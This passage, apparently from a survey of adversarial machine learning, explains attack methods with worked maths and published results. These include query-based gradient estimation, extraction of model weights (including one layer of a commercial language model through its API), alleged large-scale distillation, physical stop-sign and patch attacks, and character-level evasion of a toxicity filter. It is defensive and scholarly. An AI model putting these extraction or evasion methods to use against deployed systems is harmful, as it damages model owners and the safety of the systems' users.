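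The simplest attacks still transfer unreliably. The iterated sign method fooled its surrogate on 99.6% of images, VGG-16 on 36.5% and a vision transformer on 7.5%. The single-step version fooled the surrogate on only 49.2%, but it did better on VGG-16 (54.6%) and the transformer (11.9%). Many small steps evidently fit the perturbation too closely to the surrogate. DRA, which first retrains the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of natural images, fooled the same transformer on 75.3% of images.

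Among targeted attacks that transform the image before computing gradients, L2T did better than Everywhere in Wang and colleagues' results, although they name Everywhere as the best. L2T produced the target label on 41.5% to 93.6% of images across seven undefended networks, but succeeded less than 3% of the time against four of the five defences.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

If the target returns probabilities, an attacker can do without a surrogate. The derivative of the loss L with respect to pixel i is approximately

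(L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h,

where h is a small number and eᵢ changes only that pixel. In the four-pixel stop-sign example, the first pixel has a value of 0.5. Raising it to 0.51 gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.6059, and lowering it to 0.49 gives 0.5915. The corresponding losses are 0.501 and 0.525, and dividing their difference by 0.02 gives about −1.20. Backpropagation gave the same derivative, but this calculation needed only two queries and no weights.

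In 2017 Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues built an attack called ZOO (zeroth-order optimization) on this formula, using a version of Carlini and Wagner's loss that needs only probabilities. Estimating a complete gradient for a 224 × 224 colour image takes 301,056 queries, which would cost about $150 at Google's minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000. To avoid this, ZOO estimates the derivatives for a small random selection of pixels, changes those pixels and then selects others.

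The method fails if the service returns only labels, because both queries in the example would return "stop sign" and the difference would be zero. Researchers later developed attacks that need only labels. Wang and colleagues classify these as decision-based attacks, and attacks that use scores, such as ZOO, as score-based attacks.

### Copying a model by solving equations

Model extraction, which means copying a model through its answers, requires a much closer match to the target than evasion does. Tramèr and colleagues point out that Papernot's surrogates agreed with their targets on only about 80% of inputs, which was enough for adversarial examples to transfer. An attacker who wants to stop paying for predictions needs a copy that agrees with the target on almost every input.

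Their simplest attack copies a logistic regression, which for two inputs computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)).

The attacker knows the formula but not the weights w₁ and w₂ or the bias b. Since ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, every returned probability gives a linear equation in the three unknowns.

| Query | Returned probability | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | b = 0 |
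| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | w₂ + b = −2 |

The bias is therefore 0 and the weights are 1 and −2. For the input (1, 1), the attacker can calculate a probability of 0.269 without querying the service. Copying a model with d inputs takes d + 1 queries, however much data its owner used to train it. Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regressions for several public data sets this way, with 41 queries on average and 113 at most.

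The researchers extracted a digit classifier from Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds, for $0.07. Extracting a model that predicted income from census data took 1,485 queries and cost $0.15. Amazon converted the inputs before applying the model, for example by sorting numbers into ranges, so the researchers first had to find the limits of those ranges. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

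BigML's decision trees required a different method. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, an endpoint with a fixed label and confidence value. The researchers used the label and confidence together to identify the leaf. They changed one feature at a time and noted where the answer switched, which revealed the tests. Copying a credit-rating tree with 26 leaves took 1,150 queries and about ten minutes. As in the experiments on MetaMind, the researchers attacked models in their own accounts.

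For neural networks, the equations are nonlinear, so the attacker has to solve them approximately by gradient descent. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on networks with one hidden layer of 20 units. For a network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 1,112 queries gave a copy that agreed with the original on 98.17% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96%. AlexNet has about 27,000 times as many parameters, and the experiments don't show that the method would work at that size.

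The obvious countermeasure is to return less information. Rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on the extraction of multi-class logistic regressions. Rounding to two or three places made the copies worse, but still far better than copies made from labels alone.

Hiding the probabilities altogether had more effect. Labels alone can't determine all the weights, since weights of 10 and −20 would give the same labels as 1 and −2 in the example, but an attacker can still use the labels to find the boundary. For two-class logistic regressions, the method that Lowd and Meek had developed for spam filters took about 2,050 queries, 50 times as many as solving equations. Repeatedly retraining a copy on the inputs where its predictions were least certain reached 99% agreement with the original model after 827 queries.

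Neural networks were harder to copy from labels alone. An average of 108,200 label-only queries produced copies that agreed with the original on 99.16% of test inputs, whereas 5,410 queries with probabilities had given more than 99.9% agreement. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying a network from labels would save an attacker any money.

### One layer of a production language model

In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, including Tramèr, extracted part of several commercial language models. The last layer of such a model multiplies an internal list of numbers, h, by a matrix W to produce a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. In OpenAI's babbage model, h has 2,048 numbers and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Every list of scores equals W·h, so they all lie in a space of only 2,048 dimensions.

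An attacker who collects more than 2,048 lists can find that space with standard linear algebra. Its dimension is the length of h, and the space determines W up to an unknown invertible transformation. The interface returned only the highest few probabilities, but it also let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens, so the researchers could work out the rest.

They recovered this layer of babbage and a smaller model, ada, for less than $20. They also found the length of h for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The procedure was new, but like the attack on logistic regression, it treated precise outputs as equations in the unknown weights.

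### The distillation dispute

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models without permission. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

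The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions by sending requests through intermediaries known as "transfer stations". Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that they spread requests over pools of premium accounts. Papernot and colleagues warned in 2016 that an attacker could hide by dividing queries among many users. Their largest attack on a commercial service used about 10,000 queries, whereas Anthropic has alleged that three Chinese laboratories had over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account.

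China rejected the accusations. Embassy spokesperson Liu Chang called them a deliberate attack on the progress of China's AI industry (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). The six companies did not immediately comment. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the accusations unfounded and attributed China's progress to its own scientific strength, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

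Some of the agencies' dates are hard to reconcile. They say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the first release of R1, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. The mismatch is a reason for caution about the details, though it doesn't refute the broader allegation.

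### Is distillation the same attack?

Unauthorized distillation is closest in method to training a surrogate. The developer chooses inputs, collects the target's answers and trains another model on them. Papernot and colleagues used their surrogate to fool the target, whereas a distiller wants a model that can do the same work.

That purpose resembles one of the motives Tramèr and colleagues gave for extraction, which was to obtain a model's value without paying for it. But their attacks aimed for a copy that agreed with the target on nearly every input, and a student doesn't have to match its teacher that closely. It can have a different design, learn from other data as well and even outperform its teacher on some tasks. The 2024 attack, by contrast, recovered actual weights, but only for one layer of a language model, which can't generate text on its own.

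Distillation therefore counts as model extraction only in a broad sense that includes copying abilities. Tramèr and colleagues allow for this sense when they describe earlier work on compressing neural networks, including a well-known 2015 paper on distillation, as extraction in a non-adversarial setting. Because distillation already existed, the Chinese companies did not need to borrow from the attacks of 2016. If the allegations are true, the companies are the kind of attacker Tramèr and colleagues described, paying customers who use a model's answers to build a competing model, but their method came from ordinary machine learning.

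## Attacks with physical objects, and the dispute over how real the risk was

A customer of a web service chooses every pixel value the model receives. Someone who wants to fool a car or a security camera can alter an object, but usually not its background, and has no control over the picture the camera takes. Printers reproduce some colours inaccurately, lighting varies, and cameras add noise. As the camera moves, the object's size, position and angle in the image change, so the perturbation no longer lines up with the pixels it was computed for. A change of one or two brightness levels is often enough to fool a network that reads the image file, but may be too faint for a camera to record.

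### Photographed printouts and eyeglass frames

In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial images would still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed with a phone. They printed clean and altered ImageNet photographs side by side on an office printer, photographed the sheets by hand in normal indoor light, and used QR codes in the corners to crop and straighten each image automatically. They then classified the images with Inception v3. They had not adapted the attacks to printing or photography.

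For each attack, the researchers used 102 randomly chosen images. They also calculated a destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labelled correctly again after they were photographed. The table gives the results for changes of up to 16 brightness levels.

| Attack | Correct labels before printing | Correct labels in photographs | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
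| Fast gradient sign | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Iterated sign | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterated, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The classifier labelled 71% to 80% of the photographed clean images correctly, so all three attacks still had some effect. But the attack that worked best on image files was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterated attacks depend on subtle combinations of pixel values, which photography destroys. In simulations that supported this explanation, changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the sign-based attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the iterated ones.

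*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six images and a newer phone, and found that simple attacks did worse than before. Printing destroyed the effect of plain sign-based attacks, but when the attack accounted for the distortions, accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many cases.

In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. They could change only the pixels covered by the frames, but they could change those by a large amount. According to *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), Sharif's team collected photographs of the wearer and looked for one pattern that lowered the loss for the target identity across all of them. The glasses could make the system mistake the wearer for a chosen person, but each pair worked only for the face it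 was made for. The photographs were taken head-on, with little variation in distance or light.

### The objection that a moving camera undoes the effect

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that these conditions were too easy because a car's camera records a stop sign from many distances and angles as the car approaches. Their main target was YOLO, an object detector, which finds and labels the objects in a scene. They altered pictures of stop signs with three standard attacks, using very large perturbations (51 brightness levels for the fast gradient sign method). They printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. The table shows the share of signs that YOLO detected.

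| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign | 57% | 29% |
| Iterated sign | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

From 1.5 metres, YOLO detected the altered signs about as often as the unaltered ones. But it missed most of the unaltered signs at that distance, so the test was unlikely to reveal a moderate effect. By contrast, when signs were altered with the fast gradient sign method to fool a separate sign classifier, YOLO detected 47% of them from 0.5 metres but only 7% from 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues concluded that each perturbation works best at a particular distance. A car could therefore still recognize the sign by taking a majority vote over many video frames.

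They also attached larger printed signs, still smaller than real ones, to an actual stop sign and drove towards it in a car with a windscreen camera. In one run, YOLO labelled an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and as a stop sign in all the others. The researchers asked whether anyone could make an adversarial example that worked under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be a curiosity. Their experiment could not answer this, because they had designed all three of their attacks for a single fixed image.

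### Optimizing over many views

Athalye and colleagues published a method for making such examples the same month. Expectation over transformation looks for one altered image x′ that works on average over a range of conditions:

maximize E[ log P(t | τ(x′)) − λ · d(τ(x′), τ(x)) ]

Here τ is a randomly chosen transformation, such as a rotation or a change of light, and E is the average over all such transformations. P is the probability the network gives the target class t. The distance d compares the altered and original images as the camera would see them, and λ sets how heavily to penalize visible changes. At each step, the attack samples some transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and updates the image using the average gradient.

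The earlier three-pixel classifier, with score 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 0.5, shows why averaging helps. Suppose a camera movement shifts every value one place to the left and moves the first value to the end. The score of the shifted image is 2x₂ − x₃ + x₁ − 0.5. The image (0.4, 0.2, 0.1) scores 0.2 both before and after the shift.

A sign attack computed for the unshifted position with ε = 0.06 gives (0.34, 0.26, 0.04). This lowers the unshifted score to −0.04 and flips the label, but it raises the shifted score to 0.32. The gradients for the two positions are (2, −1, 1) and (1, 2, −1), which average (1.5, 0.5, 0). A step against the average gradient gives (0.25, 0.15, 0.1), which scores −0.05 in both positions. The third pixel stays the same because changing it would lower one score and raise the other by the same amount. The largest change to any pixel is 0.15 instead of 0.06. Athalye and colleagues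 likewise found that a wider range of conditions generally required a larger perturbation.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" first altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of scaling, rotation, shifting, brightness and noise. On average, Inception v3 gave the randomly chosen target label 96.4% of the time. For solid objects, the paper altered only the surface colours. Each pixel in a computer rendering of an object is a weighted sum of these colours, so the gradient used to choose the alterations can be calculated through the rendering. Across 200 combinations of simulated object and target, the average success rate was 83.4%.

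Finally, they had two objects 3D-printed in colour, then photographed each one 100 times from different viewpoints. They included random colour shifts among the transformations to allow for the printer's errors.

| Object and target | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, as "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, as "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognized unaltered prints of both objects every time. The turtle is strong evidence against the claim that changing the angle undoes the effect. It is weaker evidence about distance, because the simulated camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, while Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance. The method is not guaranteed to work outside the range of conditions it was optimized for.

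### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked full-size road signs over a wider range of distances. Their method minimizes

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), t) ].

The perturbation is δ, and the mask M confines it to chosen areas of the sign. J is the loss of the classifier f for the target class t. The average is over images xᵢ of the sign, which include synthetic variations and real photographs from different distances and angles. Tᵢ moves the perturbation to match the sign's position in each image. NPS is a non-printability score taken from Sharif's work. Each colour in the pattern adds the product of its distances to all the colours the printer can produce, which is zero if the colour is printable.

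To choose where to put the stickers, the researchers first allowed the perturbation anywhere on the sign, but added a penalty that concentrated it in a few places. They then placed the mask over those places and shaped it to look like graffiti.

The team trained two small sign classifiers, one mainly on American signs and one mainly on German signs. They then altered stop signs to try to make the classifiers read them as speed limit signs. They photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed signs from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame.

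| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Target label, fixed positions | Target label, moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white rectangles | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white rectangles | German | 80% | 87.5% |

These results show that camera movement does not necessarily protect a classifier. However, the researchers had cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped less precisely, the success rate of the rectangles at fixed positions fell to 70% for the American classifier and 60% for the German one.

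### A patch for any scene

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the altered object should still look normal. Their attacker prints a colourful sticker and places it anywhere in view. The patch p solves

maximize E[ log P(t | A(p, x, l, τ)) ],

where A pastes the patch into a photograph x at location l after a transformation τ, such as scaling or rotation. The average covers photographs as well as locations and transformations, so the attacker needs to know nothing about the scene. Like a universal perturbation, one patch serves for many images, but it changes a small area completely instead of changing every pixel slightly.

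In the best-known demonstration, the network VGG16 classified a photograph of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put a patch beside the banana, the classification changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch worked much better than a picture of a real toaster of the same size. On a phone app that the researchers had not used in training the patch, it worked only when it filled a significant part of the image.

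Brown and colleagues attribute the effect to classifiers having to give one label to a photograph that may show several things. A classifier therefore learns to label the most prominent one, and the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. They expected an object detector to label the patch as a toaster and still find the banana.

### From a sign classifier to a driving system

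A car's camera captures a whole street, so the car needs a detector to find the signs in the picture. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt's images and videos. Both detected the altered stop signs about as well as real ones.

The researchers gave several reasons why a detector might be harder to fool than a classifier. Cropping an image to the sign's edges and resizing it, as is done for a classifier, removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign and places its box imprecisely, so the pattern appears in a slightly different position each time. Eykholt's classifiers also took inputs of only 32 × 32 pixels, whereas each of YOLO's predictions used at least 64 × 64, including some of the sign's surroundings.

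A simpler explanation for the result is that the stickers had been optimized for two small classifiers, and perturbations designed to produce a particular label rarely transfer to a different network. The test showed that existing stickers did not threaten standard detectors, but nobody had yet optimized stickers against one.

By December 2017 two groups had fooled object detectors with physical objects. Eykholt's team extended their method to YOLO in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), using both posters and small stickers. Lu, Sibai and Fabry, who had raised the original objection, fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN with physical stop signs in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), although they needed large perturbations. *ShapeShifter* (2018) also fooled Faster R-CNN, with changes that a person would probably notice. Physical examples can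 therefore fool detectors, but Lu and his co-authors were right that success against a classifier doesn't establish this.

A detector is only one part of a driving system. Software may track a sign across frames, store it, or compare it with a map before the car acts. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

### Tests on commercial cars

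*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports what it calls the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system under real driving conditions. Other researchers used markings on a road to make Tesla's Autopilot follow a fake lane into oncoming traffic, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022).

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of sign recognition in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in February 2025. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from cars made by four of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Since the manufacturers' recognition models are secret, the researchers optimized their stickers on public models and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars.

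Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. Poor copies of the attacks can't explain the difference, because they worked about as well as first reported, or better, on the original academic models. The two exceptions still matter, because in those cases the attacks worked every time on some functions of a commercial system.

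Wang and colleagues traced much of the difference to what they call spatial memorization. Once a car has detected a sign, it keeps the sign and its location in memory until it has driven past. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while one who wants a false sign to appear needs to succeed only once. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, the sign stays hidden in 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of approaches, but a false sign almost always appears. When the researchers took this memory into account, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

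This gives stronger protection against attacks that hide signs than the majority vote that Lu and colleagues had imagined in 2017, but it makes false signs more dangerous.

Research on vehicle vision has since moved beyond signs. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) described an attack on stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two pictures taken side by side. Repeated patterns such as stripes can mislead this comparison. When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, part of the vehicle seemed close enough to trigger automatic braking. The attacker resembles Eykholt's but exploits a different weakness, which also affects conventional algorithms without neural networks and can be set off accidentally by an ordinary fence.

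### Do attackers need invisible changes?

By 2018 dozens of papers had proposed defences against small perturbations, often citing altered stop signs as the danger. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real attackers would have to keep their changes small, and sorted attackers by what each has to preserve.

| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
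|---|---|
| An appearance indistinguishable from a given original | No compelling example found |
| The content of a given original | Illegally streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| An unsuspicious appearance | Wearing a disguise to get past face recognition while guards watch |
| A message or function | Sending spam or malware |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone |

Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a subtle change to an image or object may be easier to deny or take longer to discover, but they regard subtlety as useful to an attacker, not necessary. Viewers of a pirated boxing match will tolerate a cropped picture, and a spammer can design an advertisement from scratch. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Signs also fall over in storms, so a self-driving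 car must be able to cope with a missing one anyway.

They also object to using norms to measure what people notice. Moving an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see but produces a large change by any of the usual norms.

The main argument for testing small changes is that a model must resist them to be secure, since an attacker who is free to make large changes can also make small ones. Gilmer and colleagues likewise note that a more powerful attacker can always imitate a weaker one. A fixed limit on the size of changes also gives researchers a test that others can repeat, whereas nobody can list every possible disguise.

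The argument holds for an attacker who can control the exact input and find the right perturbation. It is weaker for a camera on a road, where printing and distance may erase small changes. A model that passes the test may still fail against a patch or a bag. It may also make more mistakes on ordinary signs, and Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want such a sign classifier, even if it resists tiny perturbations.

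Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put this trade-off into a formula. If every attack on an ordinary model succeeds and all errors cost the same, a robust model is worthwhile only if

z < A · p,

where A is the ordinary model's accuracy, z is the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model can afford to lose only 0.95 percentage points. The robust CIFAR-10 network trained by Ilyas and colleagues lost 4.5 points, from 95.3% to 90.8%, so attacks would have to make up about 4.7% of its inputs. This ignores the cost of training and assumes that the robust network is as accurate under attack as otherwise.

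The result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error. If it costs 100 times as much, the threshold for the same network falls to about 0.05%, or one input in 2,000. Raff and colleagues accept that fraud could be that much more expensive, but conclude that most companies have no immediate need for robust models.

### Do attackers compute gradients?

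*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers defeat machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security staff therefore give adversarial examples low priority. In a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues reported that they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms caused by AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

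They also obtained data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and some of the others used tricks that had been known for decades. These uncertain cases would not include a well-made adversarial page, however, because the detector would be confident that the page was harmless.

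A 2021 contest gives some idea of what skilled attackers do when they can choose their methods. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they did not know, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Deployed systems may be harder to study than a single model. Facebook's spam detection had several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and it did not respond instantly, so an attacker would have had trouble learning from each attempt.

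An attacker can exploit the same weaknesses without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that a real attacker might try random changes and keep whichever work best, but assumes that the attack would otherwise work in much the same way. If so, gradient attacks are still useful for finding a model's errors, even if criminals never use them.

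Evasion is well documented. Gilmer and colleagues cite spammers who hid text in images and pirates who got films past YouTube's copyright filter by embedding them in 360-degree videos. Researchers have also fooled commercial cars. But Apruzzese and colleagues' search found no publicly confirmed case in which a malicious attacker used gradient-based adversarial examples against a deployed classifier. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites their finding for network intrusion detection, but without a new search. In their talk, Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Successful attacks may have gone unnoticed or unreported.

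## Attacks on recurrent networks that process text and speech

Text is harder to attack than images for two reasons. A gradient step from a word's embedding usually ends at a point that corresponds to no word, and replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, which makes the classifier's new label correct.

An attack on text needs a way to choose real words or characters, and some evidence that people still understand the text as before. Sound is continuous, like an image, but attacks on speech recognizers face a different difficulty because the output is a whole sentence instead of one label.

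### Following the gradient to a real word

The 2016 attack by Papernot and colleagues on their film-review classifier was an adaptation of their saliency-map attack on images. After unrolling the LSTM, they computed the Jacobian

J[i, j] = ∂y(j)/∂x(i),

which measures how strongly input step i affects output step j. In a simple recurrent network with one weight between states, the first input reaches the third output by passing through that weight twice, so the derivative contains the weight squared.

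The attack on the film reviews replaces one word at a time until the label changes. For each word, it calculates whether each of the word's 128 coordinates should increase or decrease to lower the score of the current label. It then substitutes the dictionary word whose coordinates differ from the original's in the directions that most closely match these.

Suppose embeddings had only three coordinates and the attacker wanted to replace "I", at (0.2, 0.5, −0.1), with a word whose first and third coordinates were higher and whose second was lower. The word "excellent", at (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), would match all three directions. The word "we", at (0.3, 0.6, −0.2), would match only one, although it is much closer to "I". The attack would choose "excellent" because it compares directions and ignores distance, so it does not favour words with similar meanings.

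Papernot and colleagues made an LSTM misclassify all 2,000 of its training reviews by changing an average of 9.18 words per review, where the average review had 71.06 words. But the network had overfitted these reviews, with a test accuracy of only 78.21%, and the researchers gave no success rate for reviews it had not seen.

One negative review read "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." The attack replaced the first word with "Excellent", and the network labelled the result positive. The new sentence is ungrammatical, and it isn't clear what "Excellent" contributes to its meaning. Most readers would probably still consider the review negative, but nobody tested this. Papernot and colleagues left grammar and meaning to future work.

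The example worked on a commercial sentiment service as well as on the small network. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the service, from the company ParallelDots, also changed its answer from negative to positive between the two sentences. The trick resembles how spammers add innocent words to their messages.

### Swapping single characters

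People can usually read a misspelled word, so changing characters is less likely to alter the meaning than changing words. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found an efficient way to choose which characters to change. They represent each character as a list with a 1 in the position for that character and 0 everywhere else. Replacing character a with character b removes the 1 from position a and puts it in position b, so the loss J changes by approximately

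∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a).

Suppose the derivatives at the last letter of "mood" are 0.1 for "d", 0.4 for "k" and 0.9 for "P". Replacing "d" with "k" then has a score of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and replacing it with "P" has a score of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A single backward pass gives the derivatives for every character at every position, and so a score for every swap. Testing each swap directly in a 200-character text with a 96-character alphabet would take 19,000 runs of the network.

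The score is only an estimate, because swapping a character is too large a change for the gradient to give its exact effect. HotFlip uses a beam search to find several swaps that work well together. The search keeps the ten most promising altered texts at each stage and recomputes the gradient for each. HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as series of swaps that shift the later characters.

The main target was a mixed network that sorted news articles into four topics. A convolutional layer read the characters of each word, and a two-layer LSTM read the resulting sequence of words. HotFlip could change up to 10% of an article's characters, but it could not turn one dictionary word into another. It made the network misclassify more than 90% of articles, even when success required at least 90% confidence in the wrong topic. With a confidence threshold of 50%, it changed 4.18% of the characters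 on average. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in an article about the township of Soweto moved it from "World" to "Science/Technology" with 95% confidence.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to the way character-level models represent words. Unlike a model with a fixed dictionary, which treats every misspelling as an unknown word, a character-level model computes a representation for any string, so a misspelling's representation may resemble that of an unrelated word. When they changed "local" to "loral", for example, the nearest word in the network's representation was "moral".

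The HotFlip researchers also tried replacing whole words, using a purely convolutional classifier of film reviews. To preserve meaning, they required the new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they did not allow changes to common function words. Under these rules they could create only 41 adversarial examples with one or two changed words, or 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. The LSTM attack of 2016 had no such rules, which suggests that much of its greater success came from changes they would forbid. But the networks and data also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules.

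HotFlip needs the target's weights, but Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) showed in *White-to-Black* that a network trained to imitate it can attack a model whose weights are hidden. They ran HotFlip on their own recurrent detector of abusive comments and trained a second network to predict which character it changed at each step. This network was 19 to 39 times faster than HotFlip with beam search. They then used it to alter 136 comments for Google's Perspective, a service that scores how abusive a comment is. After about five character changes per comment, the average score fell from 0.9 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments lost the label "toxic", though some of these moved only to "uncertain".

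According to *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), people easily notice the errors that character attacks introduce, and a simple spell checker can defend a model against them.

### Typing errors that nobody chose

Translation systems can fail on misspelled text even without an attacker. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) added random typing errors to text, or replaced words with misspellings that people had made in Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays. They did not use gradients or search for harmful errors.

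The table shows their results for German-to-English translation as BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. All three systems had recurrent layers, and two also used convolutions.

| System | Input layers | Clean text | Two letters swapped | Neighbouring key | Letters scrambled | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | Convolutions over characters, then an LSTM | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 | 14.02 |
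| char2char | Convolutional and recurrent, over characters | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 | 12.68 |
| Nematus | Recurrent, over fragments of words | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 10.68 |

These tests are severe, since the keyboard errors and scrambling affected every word and the swaps affected every word of at least four letters. Still, a native German speaker who had never seen the scrambled sample text translated it without trouble. Human errors did less damage, partly because the researchers had misspellings for only about 40% of the words in the German test set.

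Human spelling errors lowered Google Translate's score on the German text from 38.7 to 18.6, and accepting the first suggestion of Google's spell checker raised it only to 25.0. On Czech text, spell checking made the translation slightly worse.

Training on misspelled text helped mainly with the kinds of error it included. A charCNN model trained on scrambled German words scored 33.56 on scrambled text but only 3.00 on keyboard errors. Training on a mixture of scrambling, keyboard errors and human errors gave scores of 29.8 to 31.6 on all three. Belinkov and Bisk found that no model trained only on artificial errors performed well on human ones. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) later reported a substantial benefit from artificial errors, using a transformer, the design that replaced recurrent networks in translation. It also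 reported similar drops in score for models without convolutions, so convolutional layers did not cause the drops.

### Searching for synonyms

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that replaces words only with synonyms to try to preserve meaning. The attack needs the target model's output probabilities but not its weights or gradients. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate texts, favouring the most successful.

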